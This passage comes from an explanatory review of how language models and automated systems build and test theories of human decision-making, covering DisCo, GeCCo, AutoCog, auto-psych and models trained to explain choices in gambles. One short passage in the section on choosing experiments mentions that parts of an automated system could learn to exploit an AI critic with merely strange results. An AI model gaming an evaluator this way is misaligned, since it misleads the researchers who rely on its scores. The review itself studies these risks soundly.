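| Three options whose reward rates change | DisCo 74.5, GeCCo 80.6 | DisCo 125.0, GeCCo 125.4 |
| Recognising words seen earlier | DisCo 56.0, GeCCo 837.9 | DisCo 89.9, GeCCo 76.9 |

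The first test matches how DisCo chooses programs, and the second matches how GeCCo does. Still, guessing on the 50 word-recognition responses in the first test would score 69, so GeCCo's programs did far worse than chance there. They adjusted to each person's earlier responses, which helped them follow a sequence they had been fitted to but not predict the rest of it.

### Parameters that measure something

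Researchers often use fitted parameters to measure people, for example to test whether anxious people learn faster from losses. This works only if the parameters are identifiable, meaning that the data can determine their values. Suppose a program multiplies the difference in value between two options by a "strictness" of 2 and a "confidence" of 3. Values of 3 and 2 would give the same predictions, as would 1 and 6, so no set of choices could reveal anyone's confidence. A language model can easily write such a program, and the program could still fit the data well.

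During the search, DisCo's Cleaner looks for pairs of parameters that are very highly correlated across participants and for parameters that hardly vary between people. The language model has to merge or remove them, and the simpler program replaces the original if its BIC is about as good. Correlation is an imperfect guide to whether parameters are redundant, because two separate traits may go together in people. A more direct test, which Morris and colleagues used, is to simulate people with known parameter values and check that fitting recovers those values.

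Removing only the Cleaner made little difference to scores on the two-step task. The average BIC went from 221.2 to 218.1 with one starting model and from 221.3 to 222.3 with another. Kwon and colleagues argue that the Cleaner makes the search more stable, but the evidence is mixed. In runs without the Validator, removing the Cleaner made scores vary more with one starting model and much less with the other.

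They also checked whether the parameters were related to anything outside the task. In all five runs of the full system that started from the mixture of planning and habit, the planning parameter was lower in older people and higher in people with higher estimated IQs, as earlier research would suggest. The correlations were small, between 0.12 and 0.23 in size. Four of the five runs without the Validator showed the same pattern, so this check did not reliably detect when a search had been run without it.

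### What readers can find in the code

A program can pass every automatic check and still make little sense. One of DisCo's best programs for the two-step task stores two numbers, one for each alien a player can choose at the second step, but elsewhere uses them as the values of the two planets. It also gives the aliens the same values on both planets, although each planet has its own pair of aliens. Programs from this starting point still scored between 229 and 249, where lower is better, compared with 255 for the standard model, which mixes planning and habit.

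Another DisCo program models how people recognise words they have seen before. In the standard model, each word produces a feeling of familiarity, and a person says "yes, I saw it" if the feeling exceeds a threshold. DisCo's program limits the threshold to values between 0 and 1, where 0 is neutral and higher values mean fewer yeses. It therefore can't describe anyone who says yes to more than half of an equal mix of old and new words. With this starting point, DisCo's programs beat the standard model when parameters came from the first half of the trials (56.0 against 61.8, where lower is better), but lost when both used all the trials (89.9 against 83.5). The limit may have helped with the half-data fit by preventing overfitting to only 50 responses.

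Kwon and colleagues highlight a third program, for the task with three options. The standard model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad surprises, whereas this program uses one learning rate and lets the values of unchosen options fade. But the best score from that search was 70.3 (lower is better), and a program with one learning rate and no forgetting scored 70.6. The standard model scored 76.1, so most of the improvement seems to have come from dropping its second learning rate. The forgetting program makes the testable prediction that people will be slower to return to an option that has become the best one if they haven't chosen it for a long time. A simple tendency to repeat the last choice would not produce that pattern.

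### Adding spoken thoughts

When several programs fit people's choices equally well, other evidence about how people chose may help distinguish between them. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, asked 72 people to think aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. They then used GeCCo to find a program for each person, first from choices alone and then from choices and spoken thoughts together. Searching separately for each person lets both the kind of model and its parameters differ between people. *Modeling individual differences in learning and memory using large language models* also takes this approach.

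The researchers ran each search ten times and scored the programs on ten choices that were not in the prompt. On average, programs found with spoken thoughts had significantly lower BIC, but this held for only 59.7 per cent of participants. The researchers also sorted the programs into three main classes. Some combine amounts and probabilities within each gamble before comparing the gambles, some work directly with the difference in value between the gambles, and some apply if-then rules. For 69.4 per cent of participants, adding spoken thoughts changed the class of the best program.

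That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the class would change if researchers simply repeated the search with choices alone. With so few choices per person, the answer might be often. Some of the classes may also differ less than they seem to. If a program turns the values of two gambles, U₁ and U₂, into a probability in the usual way, then

exp(U₁) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U₁ − U₂)))

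The left-hand side handles the gambles separately and the right-hand side uses only their difference, but both give the same predictions. Xie and colleagues say the changes they found go beyond superficial differences in code. That is plausible for a switch to if-then rules, but less clear for switches between the other two classes.

The improvement in prediction is better evidence that the spoken thoughts contained useful information. People also voiced these thoughts while choosing, which Ericsson and Simon considered the more reliable kind of report. The study is a reason to treat the structure of a winning program found from choices alone as provisional, even when it predicts well. Researchers could repeat the search many times and report how often each structure wins. They could then collect process data, or give people new gambles for which the leading programs make different predictions.

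### Programs for single wrong answers

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used program synthesis to explain individual mistakes on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because the solver fills in the answer cell by cell, a wrong answer contains much more information than a wrong choice between two options.

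The researchers started with answers from more than 1,700 people and removed probable slips, such as grids with only one or two wrong cells, and copies of the grids on display. This left 7,402 wrong attempts. They showed a language model each puzzle, a reference program that gives the correct answer, and someone's wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce the wrong answer. The model had 15 tries at each distinct wrong answer, with limits of two, four or eight changed lines. Software deleted any lines that no longer affected the result, ran the program, and kept it only if it reproduced the person's answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids.

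The language model is given the outcome in advance, like the narrator who is told which product the shopper chose. But the program it writes must reproduce the same incorrect grid that the person produced, so a plausible story is not enough.

The method captured 49.1 per cent of the attempts. The researchers then tried every one-line change to the human-written reference programs, more than 16 million in all, and captured about half as many attempts on the same puzzles. Many wrong answers are therefore a few changes away from the correct rule, which is too far for a complete search to be practical.

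On the puzzles with human-written reference programs, the programs for wrong answers were an average of 19.1 per cent shorter than the reference. Part of this difference comes from the method, which can remove lines but not add any. As a control, the researchers used the same procedure to find edited programs that still gave the correct answer, and these were only 5.2 per cent shorter. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to try eight rotations and reflections of a pattern and pick the one that fits the surrounding cells. Programs for two common wrong answers always use the same reflection or rotation, which makes fourteen lines of the reference program unnecessary.

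This suggests that when people make mistakes the method can capture, they often apply a simpler rule than the correct one. LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably misses mistakes in which people make the rule more complicated. The control can't correct for that, so people may not have favoured simpler rules in the remaining half of the wrong answers.

Even a whole grid often matches more than one program. For instance, a square whose centre keeps its old colour could come from recolouring only the background cells around the centre, or from leaving out the step that fills the middle. The median number of programs per captured error was two. The researchers tested the search on 148 errors they had created. When it could change three lines, it found a matching program for all but one error, but it recovered the exact program behind the error in only about two-thirds of cases.

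The programs also show how well a wrong rule fits the examples people saw. In about a fifth of the captured attempts, the program worked on only some of the examples. In one puzzle, people had to recolour the least common shape. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that recolours the rightmost shape, which works on the first two examples but not the third. In another 1.7 per cent of captured attempts, the program worked on every example and differed from the reference only on the new grid, so the person may have found an equally reasonable rule.

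LeGris and colleagues also applied the method to two AI reasoning models. The resulting programs captured between 51 and 63 per cent of the models' wrong answers, depending on the model and its settings. These programs were also shorter than the controls, especially for the less accurate settings. But people and the AI models tended to fail on different puzzles, so similar kinds of mistake do not show that they reason in the same way.

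The researchers caution that their programs describe the rule a person may have applied, not how the person arrived at it. On the puzzles with human-written reference programs, rules that worked on only some of the examples fitted the first examples in 41 per cent of cases and the last examples in 17 per cent. People might check the examples in order and stop too soon. Alternatively, puzzle designers may tend to put simpler examples first, so a rule that misses a later complication still fits the early ones. Response times, eye movements or think-aloud reports could help decide between these explanations.

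## Systems that design and run their own psychology experiments

Another way to choose between programs that fit the same data is to run a new experiment in which their predictions differ. Some AI systems now do this with little human help. They propose theories, design an experiment to test them, recruit participants online, and revise the theories based on the results. Psychology suits this approach better than most sciences because many of its experiments need only a web page and paid participants.

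### Why new experiments help

Existing data cover only the situations that somebody chose to study. In the study behind the shopper example, the experts' validities were always 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Suppose one theory blends take-the-best with tallying, as Centaur's developers proposed. The experts' weights depend only on how they rank by validity, and a blend with a 55 per cent share of take-the-best gives weights of 1, 0.73, 0.59 and 0.52. A rival theory weights each expert by the square of their validity, which gives 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36. Both theories predict the same usual choice whatever ratings the four experts give, so data on which products people usually choose in such a study can't distinguish the two theories.

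If the validities are changed to 0.9, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.52, the two theories disagree on pair 1, where the best expert favours A and the next two favour B. The blend still gives B the higher score (1.31 against 1) because the order of the experts is the same, but the squared validities now give A the higher score (0.81 against 0.66). A new experiment with these experts would show which theory is wrong. It would also be a fairer test than old data, because nobody could have adjusted either theory to fit the results.

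Researchers can estimate in advance how useful an experiment will be. Expected information gain is the average amount by which a response would reduce uncertainty about which theory is right:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the response

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the theories, where p is the probability of each one. It is 1 bit for two equally likely theories and 0 when only one is possible. Suppose the shopper follows one of the three original strategies without error, and guesses if she is tallying and the count is tied. One choice from her would then be worth:

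| What researchers believe beforehand | Gain from pair 1 | Gain from pair 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three strategies are equally likely | 0.92 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Only tallying and the weighted sum remain, equally likely | 0 bits | 0.31 bits |

Pair 1 is the better place to start. But if she chooses B, that rules out take-the-best and pair 1 can provide no more useful information, so researchers should switch to pair 2.

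The calculation includes only the theories on the researchers' list. If the true theory is missing, the chosen experiments may separate the wrong theories well but do little to reveal that all of them are wrong. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which randomly chosen experiments led to better results than those chosen with the help of a theory.

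### How AutoCog works

AutoCog, short for Automated Cognitive Scientist, is a system that Jagadish and colleagues built and tested on the shopper's task. Researchers give it the task, two theories to start from, and rules about what its experiments and theories may contain. AI agents, all running on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, then work through a repeating cycle:

1. Two agents each defend one theory. Each designs an experiment in which its own theory should predict people's choices better than the other. It also writes a metric, which is a short program that turns the choices into a number, such as how often people followed the most valid expert. Software simulates both theories and accepts the design if the metric would reliably tell them apart with 25 participants.
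2. The system turns the two designs into web pages and recruits 25 people for each through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person makes about 96 choices.
3. Software compares the metrics from real participants with those from simulated ones. Another agent reviews every experiment so far, picks the weaker theory, and decides whether to rewrite its code or replace the theory altogether.
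4. A further agent writes up to ten new versions. Software runs each one on all the experiments so far and keeps it only if it lowers the average error. The next cycle starts with the surviving theory and its new rival.

An agent can try up to three designs with four metrics each, and if none passes the check in step 1, the system runs the last one anyway.

AutoCog draws each theory's parameters at random from the ranges the theory allows, rather than fitting them to people's choices as GeCCo does. It then simulates a group of participants and compares that group with the real one. A theory therefore has to produce human-like behaviour when it runs by itself, which Centaur sometimes failed to do. Drawing parameters at random makes overfitting less likely, but it also makes the permitted ranges part of the theory, so a good rule with badly chosen ranges could lose to a worse rule.

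### Recovering known and odd strategies

Jagadish and colleagues first ran AutoCog on simulated participants who followed take-the-best, tallying or the weighted sum. AutoCog never started with the strategy the participants followed. The researchers measured each theory's error as the mean squared difference between the proportions choosing B under that theory and under the true strategy. The average error fell from 0.066 for the starting theories to 0.013 after five cycles. The better of the two final theories in each run averaged 0.0025, close to the 0.0006 that the true strategy scored when they simulated it again.

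They then replaced some of the simulated choices with coin flips. The average error was 0.011 when they replaced half the choices and 0.029 when they replaced three-quarters. AutoCog could therefore reproduce behaviour quite well from very noisy data.

It was less successful at identifying the mechanism. Another language model compared the description and code of each final theory with the true strategy and rated their similarity from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant a recognisable variant or partial overlap. The average rating fell from 0.697 without noise to 0.604 and then 0.529 as noise increased. These averages include the weaker theory from each run, so they understate how well the best theories did. But the rating model was also a Gemini model, and it may have missed the same distinctions as the model that wrote the theories.

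Finding take-the-best is also a rather easy test, because a language model's training data will have included descriptions of it. Jagadish and colleagues therefore simulated participants using six odd strategies. AutoCog closely matched those who alternated between A and B, kept repeating their previous choice, or chose at random, with errors between 0.003 and 0.014. Its error was higher, at 0.065, for those who used take-the-best backwards, starting from the least valid expert. It found the exact mechanism for each of these four strategies in at least two of three runs.

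The other two were harder. One group of simulated participants followed only the least valid expert, and the other chose whichever product most of the three standard strategies would reject. Jagadish and colleagues say that 20 cycles were enough to find theories with similar behaviour, but the errors they report, 0.14 and 0.21, are large, given that predicting an even split on every pair would give an error of at most 0.25.

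The researchers replaced the designed experiments with random ones to test whether designing them helped. AutoCog still found take-the-best in all three runs, but it never found backwards take-the-best or the repeating strategy. With designed experiments, it had found backwards take-the-best in two of three runs and the repeating strategy in all three. This suggests that designing experiments helps, though three runs are very few. However, someone who always repeats their last choice will do so in any experiment, so random pairs should have revealed this habit too. The agents also missed it in all three runs when they designed experiments without a theory to defend, even though those experiments separated the candidate theories about as well as the original designs. So the difference may come partly from what the agents chose to measure or propose.

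In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) tested a forerunner of AutoCog on simulated data. They used three theories of how people sort things into categories, and chose experiments by expected information gain. The system identified all three theories when the data had no noise. But when more than 10 per cent of responses were random, it could not identify the theory that people learn a simple rule and memorise the exceptions. Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that GeCCo, which wrote the programs, was biased towards the other two theories.

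### One formula for three strategies

In its first run with people, AutoCog started from take-the-best and the weighted sum and carried out ten studies with 250 participants. The error of its best theory fell from 0.093 after the first cycle to 0.0097 after the fifth, which means the typical gap between predicted and actual percentages shrank from about 30 points to 10.

The winning theory gives each expert a weight of

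weight = validity^γ

where the exponent γ differs between people. This is how it handles pair 1, with the shopper's original experts:

| Exponent γ | Score for A | Score for B | Preferred product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | B, as in tallying |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.50 | B, as in the weighted sum |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.86 | B |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.650 | A, by a small margin |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | A, as in take-the-best |

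The preference flips from B to A at an exponent of about 3.9. Above about 4.9, the formula gives the same choice as take-the-best for every pair these four experts could produce. The three strategies that psychologists had treated as rivals are different settings of one parameter.

Because of this flexibility, choices on pair 1 can't refute the theory, since either choice is consistent with some exponent. But the theory does predict that nobody will reliably prefer B on pair 2, where the two best experts favour A and the other two favour B.

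The final error of 0.0097 also makes the theory look better than it is, because AutoCog selected the theory using the same ten experiments. Jagadish and colleagues therefore tested it on the older study behind the shopper example. The new theory still had the lowest error, at 0.0377, compared with 0.0537 for the weighted sum, 0.0760 for take-the-best and 0.0784 for tallying. But its typical gap was about 19 percentage points, against 23 for the weighted sum.

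Jagadish and colleagues note that Centaur's developers and GeCCo had arrived at similar models. They think it unlikely that AutoCog copied these, because by their dating the models were published after its language model's training data ends. The agreement is encouraging, but the formulas differ. The weights depend only on the experts' order in the blend from Centaur's developers, and only on the validities in AutoCog's formula. GeCCo's program uses both. AutoCog's experiments would suit a direct comparison of the three, because the validities changed between experiments.

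The scores compare percentages for whole groups, so they can't show whether each participant had a stable exponent or changed how they weighed the experts from one choice to the next. In AutoCog's other final theory, people do change their weighting, switching at random between take-the-best and a weighted sum. That theory's error was much higher, at 0.0482, but this is evidence only against this version of switching, with its permitted parameter ranges, and not against switching in general.

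### Diminishing sensitivity to ratings

In a second run, experts could give scores on a scale, such as 0 to 5, and AutoCog started from take-the-best and tallying. Neither strategy takes account of how large a difference in ratings is, and AutoCog discarded both within two cycles. One of its final theories was a weighted sum in which each extra point matters less than the one before. It converts a rating x into a subjective value:

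value = (x + c)^α − c^α

where α is at most 1 and c is a positive number. With α = 0.5 and c = 1, going from 0 to 1 adds 0.41 to the value, whereas going from 4 to 5 adds only 0.21.

The other final theory was that people treat a rating as good if it reaches some threshold and as bad otherwise, and then use a weighted sum. Both theories had an error of 0.018. Jagadish and colleagues preferred diminishing sensitivity because it had predicted a nearly even split for 20 per cent of the pairs, compared with 54 per cent for the threshold theory. That is a sensible reason, but the researchers made the final choice rather than AutoCog.

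A preregistered study with 150 new participants then tested diminishing sensitivity. Fifty of them saw pairs of products for which the theory and an older strategy predicted different choices. Their choices matched the theory's prediction 63 per cent of the time when the older strategy was the ordinary weighted sum or take-the-best, and 68 per cent when it was tallying.

The other 100 participants took two more direct tests. In one, a product might have ratings of (1,4,2,2) and its rival (0,5,2,2), so each was one point ahead on one rating. People chose the product with the advantage at the low end of the scale 58.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 54.3 to 62.1). Comparing this result with 50 per cent is fair only if the low-end advantage came from the more accurate expert as often as from the less accurate one.

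The final test raised all the ratings by the same amount, turning (2,0,1,1) against (0,2,1,1) into (5,3,4,4) against (3,5,4,4). This should have weakened people's preferences. They chose the target product 77.4 per cent of the time with low ratings and 74.5 per cent with high ones, a difference of 2.9 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.3 to 6.1 points, so it includes zero. The result is significant only on a one-tailed test (p = .036), which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. That test is legitimate because the researchers committed to it in advance, but the evidence is weak.

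The study gives fairly good evidence against the ordinary weighted sum. It is much less useful for choosing between AutoCog's two final theories, because the threshold theory was not among the rivals. People who count any rating of 1 or more as good will also prefer (1,4,2,2) to (0,5,2,2), and will have no preference between (5,3,4,4) and (3,5,4,4). A better follow-up would use pairs on which diminishing sensitivity and thresholds lead to different choices.

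Jagadish and colleagues call the finding a new fact about how people decide, but they also note that it resembles a central idea in prospect theory, that the difference between winning £100 and £200 matters more than the difference between £1,100 and £1,200. They mention, too, an older family of theories that already assigns subjective values to the attributes of products. AutoCog's contribution is to apply a familiar curve to expert ratings when people have been told how accurate the experts are. That is new relative to take-the-best and tallying, but a language model could easily have learned the curve from its training text.

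### Theories of random-looking coin flips

In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for a different problem. Like Jagadish and colleagues, they believe theirs was the first to automate the whole cycle with human participants. People in their experiments see two sequences of coin flips and choose the one that looks more random. Most people would find HTTHHHTH more random than HTHTHTHT, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.

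Auto-psych starts with four theories adapted from earlier research:

- People look for repeated patterns or long runs that would make a sequence easy to describe.
- They judge how much more likely a fair coin is to produce the sequence than some more regular process.
- They check whether the longest run is typical of what they could hold in a limited memory.
- They compare the sequence with a mental prototype that has a certain share of heads and a certain rate of switching between heads and tails.

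The system has two nested loops, and the outer one runs the experiments. An agent writes 100 to 300 possible pairs of sequences, and software picks about 32 with high expected information gain, treating all the current theories as equally likely. Other agents build the web page and recruit 40 people. Collecting the data took 25 to 48 minutes per experiment.

The inner loop improves the theories between experiments. Software fits every theory to the data so far and uses the best one to simulate participants. A critic agent then proposes eight ways the simulated choices might differ from the real ones, for example in how people respond to long runs. A theorist agent receives only the significant differences and writes new theories to account for them. The cycle runs twice, and the best theory goes back to the outer loop.

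Prystawski and colleagues instruct the theorist to build each theory around a single mechanism. Earlier versions of the system produced flexible mixtures of many rules that did not represent any specific hypothesis. The scoring also includes a small penalty for every line of code.

On simulated data, auto-psych consistently came closer to the true theory than its best starting theory did, even when the true theory was an implausible rule such as "more heads means more random". It was much less reliable without the inner loop.

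With people, Prystawski and colleagues ran the whole search three times. Each search had three rounds of 40 participants and started from the same four theories. They then fitted the winning theories to all the data, about 11,000 choices:

| Theory | Source | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from a prototype | First search | 0.664 |
| Evidence added up flip by flip | Second search | 0.651 |
| Evidence added up run by run | Second search | 0.635 |
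| Fair coin against regular process, with a penalty for balance | Third search | 0.587 |
| Fair coin against regular process | Starting theory | 0.563 |

The estimated noise ceiling was 0.80, so the best theory accounted for 83 per cent of the variation that any theory could explain. This figure was partly based on data that auto-psych had used to develop the theory. When Prystawski and colleagues fitted the theory only to data from the other two searches, its R² was 0.604, still well above the 0.499 of the best starting theory.

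### Different theories from the same search

The three searches produced theories that look different but predict similar choices. The typical difference between the percentages predicted by any two of the four winning theories was at most about 9 points. Their errors against the human data were larger, at 13 to 15 points.

In three of the winning theories, one from the first search and two from the second, the evidence for randomness falls as a sequence departs from a prototype. The third search produced a quite different explanation, in which people work out what kind of process could have generated the sequence and become suspicious if heads and tails are too evenly balanced. A psychologist who had run only the first or only the third search could therefore have reported either that people compare sequences with a mental image or that they reason about hidden causes, depending on which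 search it was.

The combined data favour the prototype theory. It predicted held-out responses better than the third search's winner by 102 log-likelihood units, about six times the standard error of the difference. No single search produced enough evidence to show this, because each chose pairs to separate the theories on its own list, and the first search's prototype theory was never on the third search's list. A fourth round could put all four winners on one list and choose new pairs on which they disagree. If the fitted prototype is close to half heads, perfectly balanced sequences would be a good place to start, because the third search's winner penalises them.

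Running an automated search several times therefore shows how much the explanation depends on chance. AutoCog's two human runs used different kinds of rating, so neither repeated the other, and another run with the same settings might have ended with a different formula. Jagadish and colleagues publish the full record of proposals and verdicts, which lets others see why the system rejected a theory, but not what another run would have found.

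### Limits of the search

Both systems can discover only what their designers let them test. AutoCog's experiments could not include a time limit, so it could not have found an effect of time pressure, and Auto-psych was restricted to eight flips, so it could not have learned how people judge long sequences. Musslick and colleagues describe the same limit in earlier automated laboratories, including ones that study yeast and new materials. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish and colleagues propose letting language models suggest and refine whole experiments, and say researchers should look for gaps in any formal language used to describe these experiments. Perception, memory and social behaviour are hard to describe in the formats that suit simple choice tasks.

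Another limit is that AutoCog checks whether a theory's code runs and predicts the data, but not whether it matches the theory's verbal description. According to the power formula's description, a large exponent produces take-the-best. In the code, a large exponent also shrinks every weight, which brings the two products' scores closer together and makes choices more random. Suppose two people are equally strict about following their scores (β = 5). On pair 1, one with an exponent of 1 chooses B 95 per cent of the time, but one with an exponent of 10 chooses A only 74 per cent of the time. The code therefore implies that people who rely heavily on the best expert are less consistent, unless they are also stricter. The description doesn't mention this, and a reader could easily miss it.

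Deciding which experiments are worth running is a harder problem. *Toward an automated science of the mind* criticises expected information gain as short-sighted, because it can favour unusual cases that separate two theories but teach researchers little. The paper proposes using a language model as a critic to score how interesting each result is, based on whether the result is new, whether a simple theory explains it, whether it shows a clear pattern in behaviour, and whether the explanation is likely to apply to other tasks. Neither AutoCog nor auto-psych includes such a critic.

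Jagadish and colleagues recognise that other parts of the system could learn to exploit the critic by producing results that are merely strange. Text tuned to please judges has the same weakness, but here it would also affect which experiments the system runs. They suggest scoring several qualities separately, including whether a result holds up and whether one mechanism explains several phenomena. That would make the critic harder to exploit, but somebody would still have to decide how much each quality counts.

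Another proposal is to run most experiments on simulated participants and test only the most promising theories on people. This would be much cheaper, but an unrealistic simulator could lead the system to discard a correct theory before testing it on people.

### What remains for people

*Toward an automated science of the mind* proposes three jobs for researchers: choosing good questions, designing the languages that systems use to express theories and experiments, and collecting rich data from people. The data could include brain recordings and spoken reports as well as choices. Researchers would spend less time working through possibilities and more time deciding what counts as an explanation.

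Musslick and colleagues give two reasons to expect a lasting role for human judgement. Some scientific goals are too subjective to turn into a score, since researchers can reasonably disagree about which of two models is better. People also notice things they were not looking for, as Alexander Fleming did when mould killed the bacteria in one of his dishes. Musslick and colleagues add that more efficient automation may make human checks rarer but more important, because one undetected error can spread through all the system's later work.

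Prystawski and colleagues worry that too few people will be able to judge theories, because researchers learn to do this partly by building and testing theories, and automation could take away that training. If everyone relies on the same few language models, scientists may also overlook good theories that those models rarely suggest. Auto-psych's winning theories were mostly cautious revisions of the ones it started with. Prystawski and colleagues can't tell whether this was because its instructions were too conservative or because the original theories were already partly right.

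## Reasons stated in words for human decisions

Outside research, people are most likely to meet a machine-made explanation of behaviour as a few sentences from a chatbot about why a customer left or a friend resigned. Language models produce such reasons in three ways:

- **Explaining a known choice.** The model learns what someone chose and then writes a reason for it. Chatbots usually work this way.
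- **Reasoning before a prediction.** The model writes out its reasoning and then predicts what people will choose, so researchers can check the prediction.
- **Sorting people's own reasons.** People say why they chose, and the model puts their answers into categories, such as wanting to avoid a loss.

### Training a model to reason about gambles

In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to reason before predicting human decisions. They used gambles that Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues had collected, with 13,102 problems for training and 1,462 for testing.

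In one problem, option A pays $27 for certain, and option B pays $25 with a probability of 90 per cent and $92 with a probability of 10 per cent. About 71 per cent of people chose B, which is worth $31.70 on average. For each problem, the model wrote 12 answers, each with some reasoning and a predicted percentage. Each answer earned

reward = 1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|

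so a prediction of 60 per cent would earn 0.89 here. There was also a small reward for using the right format. Training made answers more likely if they earned more than the average of the 12, and less likely if they earned less. Nobody scored the reasoning itself.

| System | Mean squared error | Typical gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen before training | 0.0694 | 26 points |
| Qwen trained to reason first | 0.0148 | 12 points |
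| Qwen trained on choices alone, in Centaur's style | 0.0155 | 12 points |
| Prospect theory with curves learned by a network | 0.0204 | 14 points |
| Mixture of Theories | 0.0113 | 11 points |

The last two scores come from the earlier study of these gambles. The trained version of Qwen that reasoned first did not differ significantly in accuracy from the one that did not.

To test whether the reasoning affected the predictions, Zhu and colleagues removed the final answer from each response and swapped the reasoning between the trained and untrained models. The untrained model's typical error fell from 26 to 15 points when it was given the trained model's reasoning. The trained model's error rose from 12 to 26 points when it was given the untrained model's reasoning, eliminating its improvement from training.

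The text therefore matters, but it is less clear which part. Many of the reasoning steps arrived at a prediction, and the researchers removed only the formatted answer at the end, so some of the swapped text may have contained the predicted number or a strong hint of it. A stricter test would change the stated reason and keep every number the same.

The reasoning also looked only a little better after training. Twenty volunteers, mostly graduate students and academics, compared the two models' reasoning with the predictions removed, and preferred the trained model's in 61.5 per cent of cases. Another language model, GPT-4.1, also rated the reasoning. Its ratings levelled off after the first of three passes through the data, although the prediction error was lowest near the end of training.

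### How a useful reason can be false

Zhu and colleagues also trained the model on invented choices, where they knew the true reason. In one set, simulated people preferred the option with fewer possible outcomes, whatever the amounts. If one option had a single outcome and the other had two, two-thirds chose the simpler one. The model learned to predict these choices almost perfectly, with a reward approaching 0.97 out of 1. Its reasoning mentioned complexity more often as training went on, but complexity rose only to about sixth place among the mechanisms it named, behind others that had played no part in producing the choices.

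The following pairs show how this can happen. Both options in each pair are worth $10 on average.

| Options | If people dislike risk | If people prefer fewer outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 for certain, or a coin flip for $20 or nothing | Most take the certain $10 | 67 per cent take the certain $10 |
| An equal chance of $8, $10 or $12, or a coin flip for $20 or nothing | Most take the first option | 40 per cent take the first option |

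Suppose a model writes that people dislike risk, so about two-thirds will take the certain $10. Its prediction for the first pair is exactly right. If researchers changed the text to say that people enjoy risk, the prediction would probably get worse. The original reason would then be false even though it affected the model's answer and made it more accurate. This can happen because a certain payment always has just one outcome, so the two explanations often lead to the same prediction. The second pair would show that the model's reason is wrong.

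Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model kept naming irrelevant mechanisms because its instructions described the task as predicting people's choices. That is plausible, but the model had the same instructions for the real human data, so it may have named familiar mechanisms there too, whether or not they produced the choices.

The paper's main psychological claim is that psychologists should pay more attention to rational accounts of behaviour. The evidence is that, after training on real choices, the model mentioned expected value 6,495 times and risk aversion 5,210 times, compared with 1,676 for loss aversion. But these are counts of what the model wrote, and calculating expected values is a natural first step in predicting choices between gambles, however people make those choices.

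They also accept that this kind of training probably brings out theories the model already knows rather than producing new ones. A smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, rarely mentioned expected value. Its typical error after the same training was 23 points, compared with 13 when trained on choices alone.

### Do models think people are too rational?

Language models tend to predict that people will maximise expected value, even without such training. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 9,831 problems from the same collection of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always choosing the option with the higher expected value. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and only 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions.

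The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 is partly due to the answer format. GPT-4o gave one answer per problem, A or B, while the human figures were percentages, which can't match an all-or-nothing rule as closely. But the results were similar when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for percentages. Its predictions came closer to people's choices when they asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the models followed expected value much less closely, and GPT-4-Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities on some problems. So the written reasoning, which looks like the explanation, also pushed the predictions towards careful calculation.

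A second experiment tested what people and GPT-4o infer about someone's preferences from their choices. For example, taking one red sweet instead of two others suggests a stronger liking for red than taking it when there is no alternative. GPT-4o ranked 47 such choices almost exactly as people had (correlation 0.97). Both rankings were close to those of a model that assumes people choose rationally.

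If people expect others to be rational, they may find an explanation convincing because it contains the same mistake they would make. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict choices between the gambles, so they could not compare the two biases directly. They cite Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier. No published study seems to have repeated the gambling test with models from 2025 or 2026, and the closest evidence concerns newer models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless their instructions say otherwise. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports that conversational models were less rational than reasoning models and slightly more like people, and identifies training in mathematical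 reasoning as a key difference between the two types. These results suggest that the bias may have survived or even grown, but a model that maximises its own expected gains could still correctly predict that people won't maximise theirs.

Models can also look more rational than people for other reasons. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared four models with people in a forecasting task. It measured the share of each surprise that forecasters carried into their next forecast:

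| Conditions | Ideal | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | 0 | 0.59 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Unstable | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.26 to 0.71 |

The models reacted less than people in both stable and unstable conditions, so they were closer to the ideal than people were in stable conditions but further from it in unstable ones.

Training on human choices more than halved Qwen's typical error, so the rationality bias can be reduced. But that training required thousands of problems with known answers, and no such data exist for most questions about why a particular person did something.

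### Sorting the reasons people give

Another approach starts from what people say. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) asked 86 people to choose one gamble from each of 20 pairs and to write down how and why they made each choice. The median report was 27 words long.

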